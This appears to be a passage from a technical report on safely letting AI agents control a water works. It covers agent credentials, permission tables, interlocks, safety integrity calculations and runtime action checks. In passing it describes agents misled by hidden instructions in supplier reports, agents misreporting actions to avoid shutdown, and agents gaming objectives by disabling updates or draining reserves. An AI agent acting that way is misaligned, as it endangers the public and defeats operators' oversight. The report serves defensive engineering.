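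NERC's rule of granting access by need carries over well here, because the receiving equipment can refuse a command regardless of what the agent has read. The agencies also suggest splitting the work between agents with separate roles, such as a "Reader" and an "Actuator". At the works, one agent would read the suppliers' reports and another would send commands. The split helps only if very little information passes between the agents. A free-text summary can carry a hidden instruction, while a form with a date, a pump number and a vibration reading has hardly any room for one.

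Accountability is harder to transfer. After an accident, investigators can ask the operator what she saw and why she acted. Her employer can retrain or dismiss her, and a court can hold her liable. An agent can produce an explanation too, but nobody can be sure that it matches the process that produced the command. A named person therefore has to answer for the agent, and detailed records have to supply much of what investigators now learn from testimony. NERC's supervision clause is a reasonable model, but a trainee's supervisor can watch each switch as the trainee throws it. The person in charge of an agent that makes 200 dose changes a day can answer for its limits and for the decision to leave it running, but hardly for every dose.

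Deterrence works on human operators but not on an AI agent. A background check screens out some people whose past suggests a risk, and the prospect of dismissal or prison restrains most of the others. An agent has no criminal record to check and no salary to lose. Its owner can switch it off, but the agencies warn of models that misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown, so the threat could even make the agent's reports less honest. Contracts and liability can still put pressure on the vendor and the owner, but the owner has to restrain the agent itself with equipment that blocks dangerous commands.

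An owner who applied CIP-004 to an agent word for word would end up with useful access lists and a meaningless criminal-record check.

### Whether the May 2026 guidance leaves room for plant control

CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026, together with the US National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of the other Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). The guidance mainly covers agents built on language models and sorts their risks into five groups.

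Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its job needs. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and inherits the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. Design and configuration risks include permissions that software checks only at start-up, so they keep working after somebody withdraws them.

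The agencies use the term behaviour risks for cases such as an agent meeting its objective in an unwanted way. Their example is an agent that turns off security updates so that a server never has to restart. An agent told to keep the waterworks' power bill low might run the tank down to the minimum every evening, leaving the town with no reserve for a fire. Structural risks arise when agents and tools depend on one another, so that a figure one agent made up can become the next one's input. Accountability risks concern the difficulty of tracing harm to a particular agent, tool or setting, especially when the logs are scattered or very large.

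Most of the agencies' advice on privilege and identity would suit a plant. They want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys and the least privilege its task requires. A central service should recheck the agent's identity and permissions at every request. For high-impact actions, the agent should receive a credential just in time and lose it afterwards. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to the logs.

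In the introduction, the agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give it broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. This is a difficulty for a plant owner who wants an agent to dose a town's chlorine, which is not low-risk by any ordinary reading. If followed literally, the advice would limit the agent to tasks such as reading gauges and drafting maintenance plans.

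Other parts of the document are harder to reconcile with such a strict rule. The agencies explain how to handle high-impact actions, and for high-stakes ones they want several agents to agree and a person to approve. This would be odd advice if agents should never be involved in such actions. It may be only a precaution, since the agencies also want oversight that stops an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones. They wrote the guidance for IT environments. For governance in OT, they refer readers to CISA's December 2025 principles, which warn against letting language models make safety decisions. The agencies present their caution as suited to a time when standards and test methods are immature, so they may relax it later.

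An owner who wants an agent to do more than read data and give advice could argue for assessing the risk of each command rather than of the equipment it controls. The agencies themselves recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. If a device outside the agent's control keeps every dose between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L, choosing a dose within that range is low-risk, even though the doser could poison the town without that limit.

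The argument is sound, but it makes safety depend entirely on the device, which has to work when the agent misbehaves and has to be out of the agent's reach. The argument also covers only routine adjustments. If a storm, a burst main and a power shortage coincide, the best plan may well be outside the permitted range. The agent would then have to submit its plan to a person, at a time when acting alone would be most useful.

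### Short-lived credentials, separate logs and sub-agents

NIST began work on the identity of agents in 2026, through its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) consists mostly of questions for industry, such as how to identify an agent, revoke its keys and tie its actions to a person's approval. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project was still collecting comments in November 2026, according to its NCCoE page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, where "SI", for "super intelligence", has replaced "AI". The three use cases in the original paper are office work, security analysis and software development, so a water works cannot expect a ready-made design from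 this project soon.

Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need. This is very hard for an office agent with e-mail, a browser and many shared folders. It is easier at a plant, because whatever the agent plans, it can act only by sending commands to a few pumps, valves and a doser, and an engineer can set a limit for each of those.

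The basic techniques already exist. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the people behind the paper, recommends using established standards such as SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity, and OAuth 2.0, which issues tokens for limited access. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to show what it may do. The post warns against permanent keys, because anyone who obtains a copy can use it, and copies are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs.

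At the works, the agent could use a short-lived credential to change the chlorine dose. Its software first proves its identity to an authorisation server. The server looks up the agent in the registry, checks that it may set the dose, and issues a token valid for five minutes and only for the doser. The agent sends the new dose with the token and signs the message with its private key. A gateway, a small computer in front of the doser's controller, checks the token and signature, records the command and passes it on. The gateway is necessary because many older controllers execute any well-formed command they receive. The next dose is due about seven minutes later, after the token has expired.

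A stolen token is of little use, because it expires within minutes and doesn't work without the private key. But the arrangement doesn't protect against a misled agent. An agent that has read a forged maintenance report will request a token in the normal way and receive a valid one. The server is also another point of failure. If it stops issuing tokens, the agent can no longer send commands, and the controller has to keep operating safely without the agent.

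Separate identities matter most after something has gone wrong. NIST describes people who let an agent use their accounts, which makes the agent's actions look like theirs. If the agent at the works used the operator's login, the log would show that she set the dose at 3 a.m., and she could not prove otherwise. If the agent has its own identity, each log entry can record the running copy of the agent, its version, the person responsible for it and the documents it had read before it acted. The record of what it had read could help investigators tell a mistake from an attack.

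Delegation complicates this, because some agents can start other agents to do part of their work. NIST's post describes draft specifications meant to ensure that authority shrinks each time one program passes it to another. The rule is easy to write down as an overlap between two sets:

permissions of the sub-agent = permissions of the agent ∩ permissions in the grant

A sub-agent gets only the privileges that appear in both the main agent's own permissions and the grant. Suppose the main agent may set the pumps between 700 and 1,200 cubic metres an hour, and it grants a sub-agent the range from 900 to 1,400. The sub-agent can use 900 to 1,200. If the grant also includes interlock settings, that part has no effect, because the main agent never had permission to change them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every grant to have an expiry time and to leave a record of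 who granted what to whom.

The overlap rule does not work for totals. If the main agent may change the dose ten times an hour and starts five sub-agents with the same permission, the sub-agents can make 50 changes an hour without any of them exceeding its limit. The gateway therefore has to count the commands from the main agent and all its sub-agents together. A sub-agent might also ask the main agent to send a command the sub-agent is not allowed to send, which is the confused deputy problem again. The works can avoid both problems by letting sub-agents read and calculate but never send commands.

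### A permission table for the water works

The table below assigns one of the five degrees to each kind of access. It assumes that the agent has its own login, every command goes through the gateway, and the inflow stays at 1,000 cubic metres an hour unless somebody changes it.

| Access or command | Worst plausible result | Agent's authority | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges, meters and archive | An attacker learns how the works runs | Read | The archive logs each query |
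| Suppliers' reports and e-mail | Hidden instructions reach the agent | Read | A separate reader agent passes on fixed fields only |
| Maintenance and demand plans | Poor advice | Recommend | None |
| Delivery pumps, 700 to 1,200 m³ an hour | Low pressure in town, or a full tank at its minimum after 17.5 hours | Act within limits | Five-minute tokens |
| Delivery pumps outside that range | A full tank at its minimum after 7 hours | Act after approval | A named operator approves |
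| Inflow valve | With the pumps at maximum, a full tank at its minimum after 2 hours 20 minutes | Recommend | The operator moves the valve, so the agent never commands both |
| Chlorine, 1.5 to 2.5 mg/L | Slightly weak or strong treatment | Recommend for six months, then act within limits | Each new version of the agent starts again at "recommend" |
| Chlorine below 1.5, or above 2.5 and up to 4 mg/L | Surviving germs, or complaints about the water | Recommend | The operator enters the dose |
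| Chlorine above 4 mg/L | Dangerous water | None | The human operator has no authority for this either |
| Alarm limits, gauge calibration, controller programs | Nobody notices the next fault | Recommend | An engineer makes the change |
| Interlocks, logs and the agent's own permissions | The agent escapes the other limits in this table | None | Only engineers with separate logins have access |
| Starting sub-agents | Many agents acting at once | Read and calculate only | Each grant expires after 30 minutes |

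An owner who follows the low-risk advice strictly would lower every entry above "recommend" to that level, leaving the agent with no login that can control equipment. Even as the entries stand, none lets the agent act freely. Its widest independent authority is over the pumps, where people have hours to notice a mistake.

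## What an interlock is and how much risk it removes

The agent at the water works is permitted to order doses of up to 2.5 mg/L, but the doser can deliver far more. If a wrong order gets past the permissions, the town's safety depends on other safeguards to block it. Engineers have been building interlocks for this purpose for more than 150 years, and they can estimate how much risk one removes.

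An interlock is a mechanism that prevents or stops a dangerous action or state, whatever the operator commands. For example, the door switch of a microwave oven cuts the power when the door opens, and no button on the front panel overrides it. An interlock in a plant works the same way whether the operator is a trainee, the chief engineer, an intruder or an AI agent.

Several weaker measures look similar on paper. The table compares what happens at the works when somebody orders 10 mg/L of chlorine.

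| Measure | Effect on an order for 10 mg/L | What has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the agent's prompt | The agent probably never gives the order | The model follows this text over any other text it reads |
| Written procedure | The operator notices the figure and corrects it | A person remembers the rule and has time to apply it |
| Alarm | The doser delivers 10 mg/L and a horn sounds | A person hears the horn, believes it and acts in time |
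| Software permission | The gateway refuses the order if the sender's login does not allow it | The settings are correct and the sender has no stronger login |
| Interlock | The doser cannot deliver the dose, or stops | The device works |

An interlock acts on the state of the plant, whereas a software permission, the control most similar to it, depends on who gives the order. An engineer with full rights could send a command for 10 mg/L through the gateway, and the interlock would still stop the doser. An interlock may run on a computer, as many modern ones do, provided that no command from the operator can prevent it from acting.

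### Railway interlocking

The founding example of an interlock comes from the railways. In a nineteenth-century signal box, the signaller pulled levers that moved the signals and the points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. Only her attention kept her from showing a clear signal to two trains heading for the same piece of track. John Saxby patented an early remedy in Britain in 1856, and other engineers soon improved on it by connecting each lever to a notched metal bar under the floor. Pulling one lever pushed a piece of metal into the notch of another lever's bar and locked that lever in place.

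Suppose a line from the north and a line from the south merge into one track. The signaller has one lever for the points and one for each line's signal. Each lever has two positions, so there are eight combinations. The interlocking allows the north signal to clear only if the points are set for the north line and the south signal is at stop, and the reverse for the south signal. It also locks the points while either signal is clear. This leaves four combinations. Both signals can be at stop with the points set either way, or one signal can be clear with the points set for its line. The interlocking prevents the signaller from setting conflicting routes, but not from delaying a train needlessly.

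The early frames responded only to lever positions, so they could not protect a train if no lever position indicated it was there. At Quintinshill in Scotland in 1915, signalmen forgot a train standing on the main line within sight of their box and cleared the signals for another. More than 200 people died. The rules required the signalmen to put a metal collar on the signal lever as a reminder, but they had not done so.

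A track circuit detects trains by sending a weak current through the rails to hold a relay in place. A train's wheels short the current, the relay drops, and the interlocking keeps the signal at stop. A broken wire or a flat battery also drops the relay, so the most likely faults delay traffic rather than endanger it.

### Start conditions, trips and safety instrumented systems

Plants use interlocks in two main ways. One is as a start condition, which prevents a machine from running until certain things are true. At the water works, the doser may run only while a flow switch detects moving water, because chlorine pumped into a standing pipe would collect there and reach the first customers all at once. The delivery pumps may start only if the tank level is above 1.5 m.

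A trip acts on a machine that is already running, automatically moving the plant to a safe state when a measured value passes a limit. The chlorine trip at the works has a second chlorine meter just behind the doser, a small logic unit that compares the reading with a fixed limit, and a switch that cuts power to the doser. The switch also stops the delivery pumps, because water without chlorine would also be a hazard. The limit must be set somewhat below 4 mg/L because meters take time to respond. At a delivery rate of 900 cubic metres an hour, 30 cubic metres of water pass during a two-minute delay.

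The meter, logic unit and switch together form a safety instrumented system, a set of separate sensors, logic and final devices used only to carry out trips. It plays no part in setting the daily dose.

Two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) govern this equipment. IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in any industry. IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, and water engineers can borrow its methods. The main part of the IEC 61511 set that IEC (2026) sells is still the 2016 edition, with a 2017 amendment.

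IEC 61508 calls the task of such a system a safety function, which has to achieve or maintain a safe state in respect of one specific hazardous event. The definition appears in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469. Because each function covers one specific event, the owners of the works need one for too much chlorine, another for too little and a third for a low tank, and they have to assess each separately.

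A protective system can itself break. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) repeats the standard distinction between a fault, an error and a failure. Lime scale on the trip's meter is a fault, an abnormal condition. If the meter then reads 2 mg/L when the true value is 5 mg/L, the difference is an error. If the trip does not act as a result, that is a failure.

### How often a trip fails when needed

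A demand is an occasion when a protective function is needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the function will fail when needed. Engineers estimate the PFD of a trip with one meter, one logic unit and one switch from two numbers.

The first number, λ, is the rate of undetected dangerous failures per hour. It leaves out failures that stop the doser needlessly, because staff notice those at once, and failures that the device reports by itself. The second, T, is the number of hours between tests. At t hours after a test, the chance that the trip has already broken is about λ × t. The chance starts at zero and grows to λ × T just before the next test, so its average is

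PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

If the rate is 0.000001 per hour and technicians test the trip once a year (every 8,760 hours), the result is 0.00438, so the trip misses about one demand in 230.

The standards sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The middle column of this table applies to functions that face no more than one demand a year, and the right-hand column applies to those that face more.

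| Level | Average PFD, low demand | Dangerous failures per hour, high or continuous demand |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Since the standard's first edition, IEC (1998), the lowest failure probability that can be claimed for a single system has been the bottom of the SIL 4 band. An assessor is unlikely to accept a lower figure, even if an engineer has calculated one.

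The chlorine trip's PFD of 0.0044 falls in the SIL 2 band, but maintenance can easily move it out. If the works tests the trip every five years, the PFD rises to 0.022, which is SIL 1. A yearly test that finds only 90% of the possible faults also reduces the trip to SIL 1 if the other 10% stay hidden for its working life of 20 years. The faults the test can find then contribute 0.0039 to the PFD and the hidden ones 0.0088, for a total of 0.0127. Switching the trip off for eight hours a year to clean the meter adds 0.0009, unless the agent stops dosing during the work.

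The formula covers only hardware that wears out or breaks at random. A technician who sets the trip's limit to 40 mg/L by mistake creates a systematic failure, which the Bureau's text describes as one that only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove. The trip then fails on every demand until somebody corrects the setting. A SIL therefore requires a disciplined way of designing, programming and checking the function, as well as a low PFD.

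Systematic failures are a strong reason to keep an interlock's logic small. Tim Roxey and a working group of control-system suppliers (2025) recall in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* that when digital devices replaced analogue circuits in nuclear plants, their programs were too large to verify with formal methods. Some engineers put the practical limit for such verification at about 20,000 lines of code. For certain extremely high-impact systems, engineers wrapped the complicated controller in a simple logic device that they could test completely. An AI agent is far more complicated than those controllers, so the case for wrapping it in such a device is even stronger.

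### The chlorine calculation

Suppose one dose change in 100,000 is dangerous and would push the chlorine above 4 mg/L. At 200 changes a day, the agent makes 73,000 a year and causes, on average, 0.73 demands a year on the protective equipment.

Two layers of protection stand in the way. The controller at the doser has a dose limit in its ordinary program, with an assumed PFD of 0.1. IEC 61511 generally allows no more credit than this for an ordinary control system. The second layer is the trip. If the layers fail independently of each other, the number of overdoses a year is

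demands × PFD of the first layer × PFD of the second layer

| | AI agent | Human operator |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a year | 73,000 | 730 |
| Demands a year | 0.73 | 0.0073 |
| Dangerous orders that pass the controller's limit | 0.073 | 0.00073 |
| Overdoses a year, after the trip | 0.00032 | 0.0000032 |
| Average time between overdoses | About 3,100 years | About 310,000 years |

Suppose the owners will tolerate 0.0001 overdoses a year, or one in 10,000 years. With the same equipment, the human operator meets this target easily and the agent misses it by a factor of three. The trip needs a PFD of 0.0014 or better to meet the target with the agent, but only 0.14 with the operator, which is too weak for even SIL 1. A trip that was more than adequate under a human operator can therefore become inadequate when an agent takes over, even if the trip itself has not changed.

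The comparison assumes the agent and the operator are equally reliable per change. If the operator makes one mistake in every 1,000 changes, she also causes 0.73 demands a year, and replacing her with the agent does not make the town less safe. An owner should find out her error rate before treating the old arrangement as the standard.

The owners could close the gap by testing the trip every three months instead of every year. This would lower the PFD to 0.0011 and the overdoses to 0.00008 a year, which meets the target. Limiting the agent to 60 changes a day would also meet it, but just barely. Using a better agent would be much harder than testing more often, because the agent could make no more than one dangerous change in about 320,000, and showing that from a clean record alone would take about 13 years. An extra alarm would probably not help. Designers often credit an alarm and a trained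 operator with stopping nine demands in ten, but only if the operator has enough time to respond, and here the water leaves for the town within minutes.

The calculation stops working if the agent is less reliable. At one dangerous change in 10,000, the agent causes 7.3 demands a year, but the low-demand method covers at most one. With the trip on its own, the formula would give 7.3 × 0.0044, or 0.032 overdoses a year. That is too high, because the trip breaks only 0.0088 times a year (0.000001 × 8,760) and the first overdose after each failure would normally reveal it.

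A yearly test hardly matters here, because a dangerous order arrives every 50 days and would expose a fault first. The controller's limit reduces the number of dangerous orders that reach the trip, but if the limit fails, all of them reach the trip until somebody notices. At this demand rate, engineers have to work with dangerous failures per hour. The target of 0.0001 a year equals about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is at the demanding end of SIL 3 if one protective function has to meet it alone. This trip's rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour, about 90 times too high.

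### A dosing pump too small to overdose

The works could instead buy a doser that cannot deliver a dangerous dose. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk, with inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. A trip belongs to the second step and a warning label to the third.

The pump can be sized by calculating the chlorine concentration. In milligrams per litre, this is the grams of chlorine delivered per hour divided by the cubic metres of water delivered per hour. If the works never delivers less than 700 cubic metres of water an hour, a pump with a maximum of 2.7 kilograms of chlorine an hour can reach at most 2,700 / 700, or 3.9 mg/L. It can still reach 2.25 mg/L at 1,200 cubic metres an hour and 1.8 mg/L at the works' maximum of 1,500, both within the range the engineers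 accept.

If the agent orders 10 mg/L from this doser, the pump runs at full speed and the water stays below the danger level. The order no longer counts as a demand, so this hazard is the same whether the agent gives one such order a year or a thousand. This doser is the only measure in the example that removes the owners' need to estimate the agent's error rate for this hazard.

The small pump could not provide the 3 mg/L that the operator might want at a high flow on the night of the storm. It also limits the volume of liquid, not the amount of chlorine in it. If the supplier delivers a solution twice as strong as usual, the maximum dose at 700 cubic metres an hour becomes 7.7 mg/L. If a burst main or a closed valve cuts the flow to 300 cubic metres an hour, even the usual solution gives 9 mg/L. The works would therefore keep the trip and raise the flow switch's setting so that the doser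 stops when the flow falls below 700. But the trip would now have to guard against only a few unusual chemical deliveries and faults, instead of 73,000 decisions a year.

### Whether the layers are independent

Multiplying 0.1 by 0.0044 is correct only if the controller's limit and the trip fail independently. Real layers often share a meter, a power supply or the technician who calibrates them. Suppose a shared cause has disabled both on one demand in 1,000. The chance that both fail rises from 0.00044 to 0.00144, and the overdoses rise to 0.00105 a year, ten times the target. The shared cause then accounts for most of the double failures, even though it is too rare for anyone at the works to have seen it.

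In December 2005, the level gauge on a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, stuck while the tank was filling, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow when the tank was full, but staff had not fitted the padlock that held the switch's test lever in its working position, so it did not work. The tank overflowed, and the explosion that followed injured more than 40 people. The gauge and the switch were different devices with different wiring, but the same site maintained both.

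Adding a second trip has the same problem. If either of two identical trips can stop the doser, and they fail independently, their combined PFD is about (λ × T)² / 3, or 0.000026. Engineers usually assume that some fraction of failures affects both trips at once, for instance because the same scale forms on both meters. If that fraction is 10%, these shared failures alone contribute 0.1 × 0.0044, or 0.00044, to the PFD. The second trip then improves the PFD about tenfold, rather than by the factor of 170 calculated for independent failures. Using different makes of meter, based on different measuring principles, would lower that fraction.

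When an agent runs the process, a fault in the protection can also cause the demand on it. Suppose the agent and the trip both use the same chlorine meter, and it begins to read low. The agent raises the dose, while the trip gets the same low reading and does nothing. The agent has reasoned correctly from a false number, and it gives its dangerous order exactly when the trip cannot detect the danger. The PFD of 0.0044 is an average over the year and does not apply to that moment. The trip therefore needs its own meter, which the agent does not use, even if access to both readings would make its dosing more accurate. A separate program could still usefully compare the two meters, since a growing difference exposes the fault.

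The agent's mistakes may also come in clusters. An average of 0.73 demands a year could mean one every 16 months, or ten in one afternoon after a faulty update and then none for 14 years. If the trip is broken that afternoon, all ten orders get through.

A second AI model is an especially doubtful protective layer. In Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated chemical plant, having the smallest model review its own actions did not reduce the number of shutdowns. The Bureau of Indian Standards lists ways to make redundant AI systems differ, including using separate teams, training data, hardware and sensors. But two models from different vendors could still have learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, and nobody has a good figure for how often this happens.

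None of these figures accounts for someone disabling the trip on purpose. BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft of the next edition of IEC 61508, would require engineers to consider malicious actions in their hazard analysis, but separate security standards cover the precautions against them.

### AI inside a safety function

A trip that used AI might catch dangers that a fixed limit misses, such as a combination of flow, temperature and chlorine readings that usually comes before an overdose, but it would be hard to justify under current standards. IEC 61508-3, which covers software, dates from 2010. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at Analog Devices, summarises it as not recommending AI at any level above SIL 1 and making no recommendation either way at SIL 1. The entry itself,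 titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is narrower and refers to using AI to correct faults in a running system. A developer may also still use a technique that is "not recommended" if the assessor accepts the justification. But the standard offers no accepted way to show that a trained model is safe enough, so the practical effect is close to what the blog post describes.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, goes into much more detail. As a technical report, it explains methods without imposing requirements. It sorts uses of AI into levels by their connection to a safety function, and each level has a counterpart at the water works.

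| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the water works |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | A neural network that decides when to stop the doser |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, without making decisions | A model that checks the trip's meter for drift |
| B1 and B2 | Used only while developing the safety system | A model that helps engineers to write or test the trip's program |
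| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The dosing agent, whose mistakes cause demands on the trip |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | An agent that drafts maintenance plans on a separate network |

The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives, as its example for level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A dosing agent does this, so it remains relevant to functional safety even if it has no access to the trip.

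A second scale classifies the technology. In class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. In class II, they need additional methods, such as extra testing and monitoring, to reach the necessary risk reduction. For class III, no adequate set of methods was known when the report appeared. According to the report, deep-learning models are expected to fall mostly into class II or III. A large language model that devises its own plans probably belongs in class III.

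A class III agent at level C has no recognised route to acceptance, while at level D the existing standards apply whatever the class. The owners could try to move the agent from C to D for the overdose hazard. Using a dosing pump too small to overdose would be a good argument for this, because the agent's orders could no longer create a need for a trip. Adding a trip alone would not be a good argument, because the agent's orders would still determine how often it has to work.

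The report's successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. Its first part covers AI within a safety function, AI used to develop a safety function, and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN. The water works' trip is an example of the last kind. The specification was still in progress in 2026. The comment period on the committee draft of its third part, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

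The third edition of IEC 61508 is due to refer to this specification. In the draft scope from BSI, the standard applies to class I software on its own and to class II software only in combination with TS 22440. It does not apply to class III software, although the SIL of the hardware running it can still be assessed. Voting on Part 1 closes on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), and the 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Until it appears, the 2010 edition remains the published one.

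Some suppliers would go further than these standards. Roxey and the suppliers draw a "bright line" between generative AI and other machine learning. They would let generative AI only advise a person in the most critical systems, but would let other machine learning act on its own even in "advanced safety instrumented systems". They reason that machine learning can be deterministic, meaning the same input produces the same output, so engineers can test it. The International Society of Automation hosted the group, but the briefing is not its official position.

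Tests of a deterministic system are repeatable, but they can still miss failures. A neural network may trip the doser correctly for a million combinations of readings and fail on the next one, and it will then fail on that combination every time. A simple trip compares one number with one limit, so an engineer can check a few readings on either side of the limit and know how the logic will treat all the others. An owner who wants the benefit of machine learning could add a network that can stop the doser but can't keep it running. The simple trip would then work as before, and the network's mistakes would cause needless stops, which are costly but noticeable to staff.

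The draft amendment to the railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, would make a similar separation. It would acknowledge the potential of AI and machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical and give examples of possible uses.

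## Checking each action against limits before it is carried out

The chlorine trip at the water works stops the doser only after a meter has shown too much chlorine. An action check can stop a bad command before it reaches the equipment. It is a simple program, separate from the agent, that accepts, alters or refuses each command. At the works, it would run on the gateway that already checks the agent's tokens. A token shows only that the agent may command the pumps, whereas an action check also takes the state of the plant into account. For example, pumping 1,500 cubic metres an hour is harmless when the tank is full but dangerous when it is nearly empty.

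Suppose an agent may set the chlorine dose between 1.5 and 2.5 mg/L. The check accepts an order for 2.2 and could reasonably cut an order for 2.6 to 2.5. It should refuse an order for 10 and alert the operator, because an agent that orders that much has probably misread something, and its next orders are suspect too. Whenever the check changes an order, it has to report the new value to the agent. Otherwise the agent will plan its next steps from the wrong value.

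### The Simplex architecture

The standard design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. The usual reference for its underlying idea is *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 article by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture was originally meant for testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers while they were running. An infrastructure owner faces much the same problem if its AI vendor replaces the model every six months.

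Sha illustrates the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a company has a fast program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one, bubble sort, that it has proved correct. It runs the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A short routine then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, bubble sort sorts the items instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort can take 499,500. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would hold even if a human took the fast program's place.

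Commands to a plant are harder to check because no short routine can determine whether 1,200 cubic metres an hour is the right amount to pump this morning. But a program can calculate whether a command would leave the plant in a state from which a simpler controller could still keep it safe. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might take the plant out of those states and to give the others "the benefit of doubt".

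Simplex needs three parts besides the agent. One is the back-up controller, which for the tank at the works is a few lines of conventional logic that run the delivery pumps at 900 cubic metres an hour or at the rate of the inflow, whichever is lower. The level then cannot fall, so the back-up can take over at any level above the minimum of 1.5 m and keep it above that minimum. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls states from which the back-up can do this "recoverable".

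The monitor reads the tank level, say every five minutes, and the switching rule then determines whether the back-up takes control of the pumps. The switch must happen before the level reaches 1.5 m, because the tank keeps draining between readings. A common method is to add a margin equal to the fastest possible rate of change multiplied by the time between readings. The level falls fastest, at 1.5 m an hour, when the inflow has failed and the pumps are at their maximum. That is 0.125 m in five minutes, so the back-up takes control at 1.625 m.

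The works also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a decision module that returns control once the system is safe and stable. If the works did this at 1.63 m, control might switch back and forth between the agent and the back-up all night. If it waits until 2.0 m instead, the back-up stays in control for three and three-quarter hours, because with normal inflow it raises the level by 0.1 m an hour. During that time the town gets 900 cubic metres an hour, even if the agent had good reasons for supplying more.

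The back-up can be much less capable than the agent. In the F-16's automatic system for avoiding crashes into the ground, the back-up is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). But a weak back-up restricts what the agent may do, since the agent must never bring the plant to a state that the back-up cannot handle. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777's sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that a simpler controller, based on the older Boeing 747's, can handle.

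Engineers normally have to verify the back-up, the monitor and the switching rule in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks at run time can replace the advance proof for the back-up. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. This would help where no simple back-up exists. Advance verification suits a waterworks better, because its engineers already understand the pump logic.

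Even a verified back-up protects only what its designers built it to protect. If the inflow fails completely, the back-up at the works stops the pumps, which keeps the tank above its minimum but leaves the town without water.

### Positive train control

American railways already use positive train control (PTC), which overrules the crew by braking a train when they fail to obey a signal or a speed restriction. By 29 December 2020 it was working on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*.

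PTC continuously calculates a braking curve for each train, taking account of its speed and the locomotive's control settings, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) explains. The basic physics fits on one line:

stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a freight train is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 metres a second, and can slow by 0.2 metres a second every second. It needs about 1,235 m to stop. At 40 km/h it needs a quarter of that, about 310 m. The point where the driver has to brake for a red signal therefore depends on the train's speed. The system compares the remaining distance with the stopping distance, plus a margin, and brakes only if the driver has not braked in time. It also calculates a warning curve so that it can alert the driver first. At 80 km/h, a warning 15 seconds before the system brakes would come about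 330 m earlier.

Positive train control (PTC) stops trains that their drivers had under control if its braking curve is too cautious, and lets heavy trains slide past the signal if the curve is too optimistic. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) put the reliability of PTC at "well over 99%" but still listed an improved braking algorithm among its next tasks.

PTC is a good precedent for an action check, but it has two advantages that a water works lacks. A train is usually safe once it stops, but cutting off a water supply is itself an emergency. PTC's designers also had a short list of accidents to prevent: collisions between trains, derailments from speeding, entry into work zones and movement through a wrongly set switch. They did not have to prevent a train from hitting a car stuck on a level crossing.

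### The control-barrier condition

A braking curve tightens the limit gradually as the train approaches the signal. Control engineers use a general form of this idea, called a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory and applies it to robots, including one that has to walk across stepping stones.

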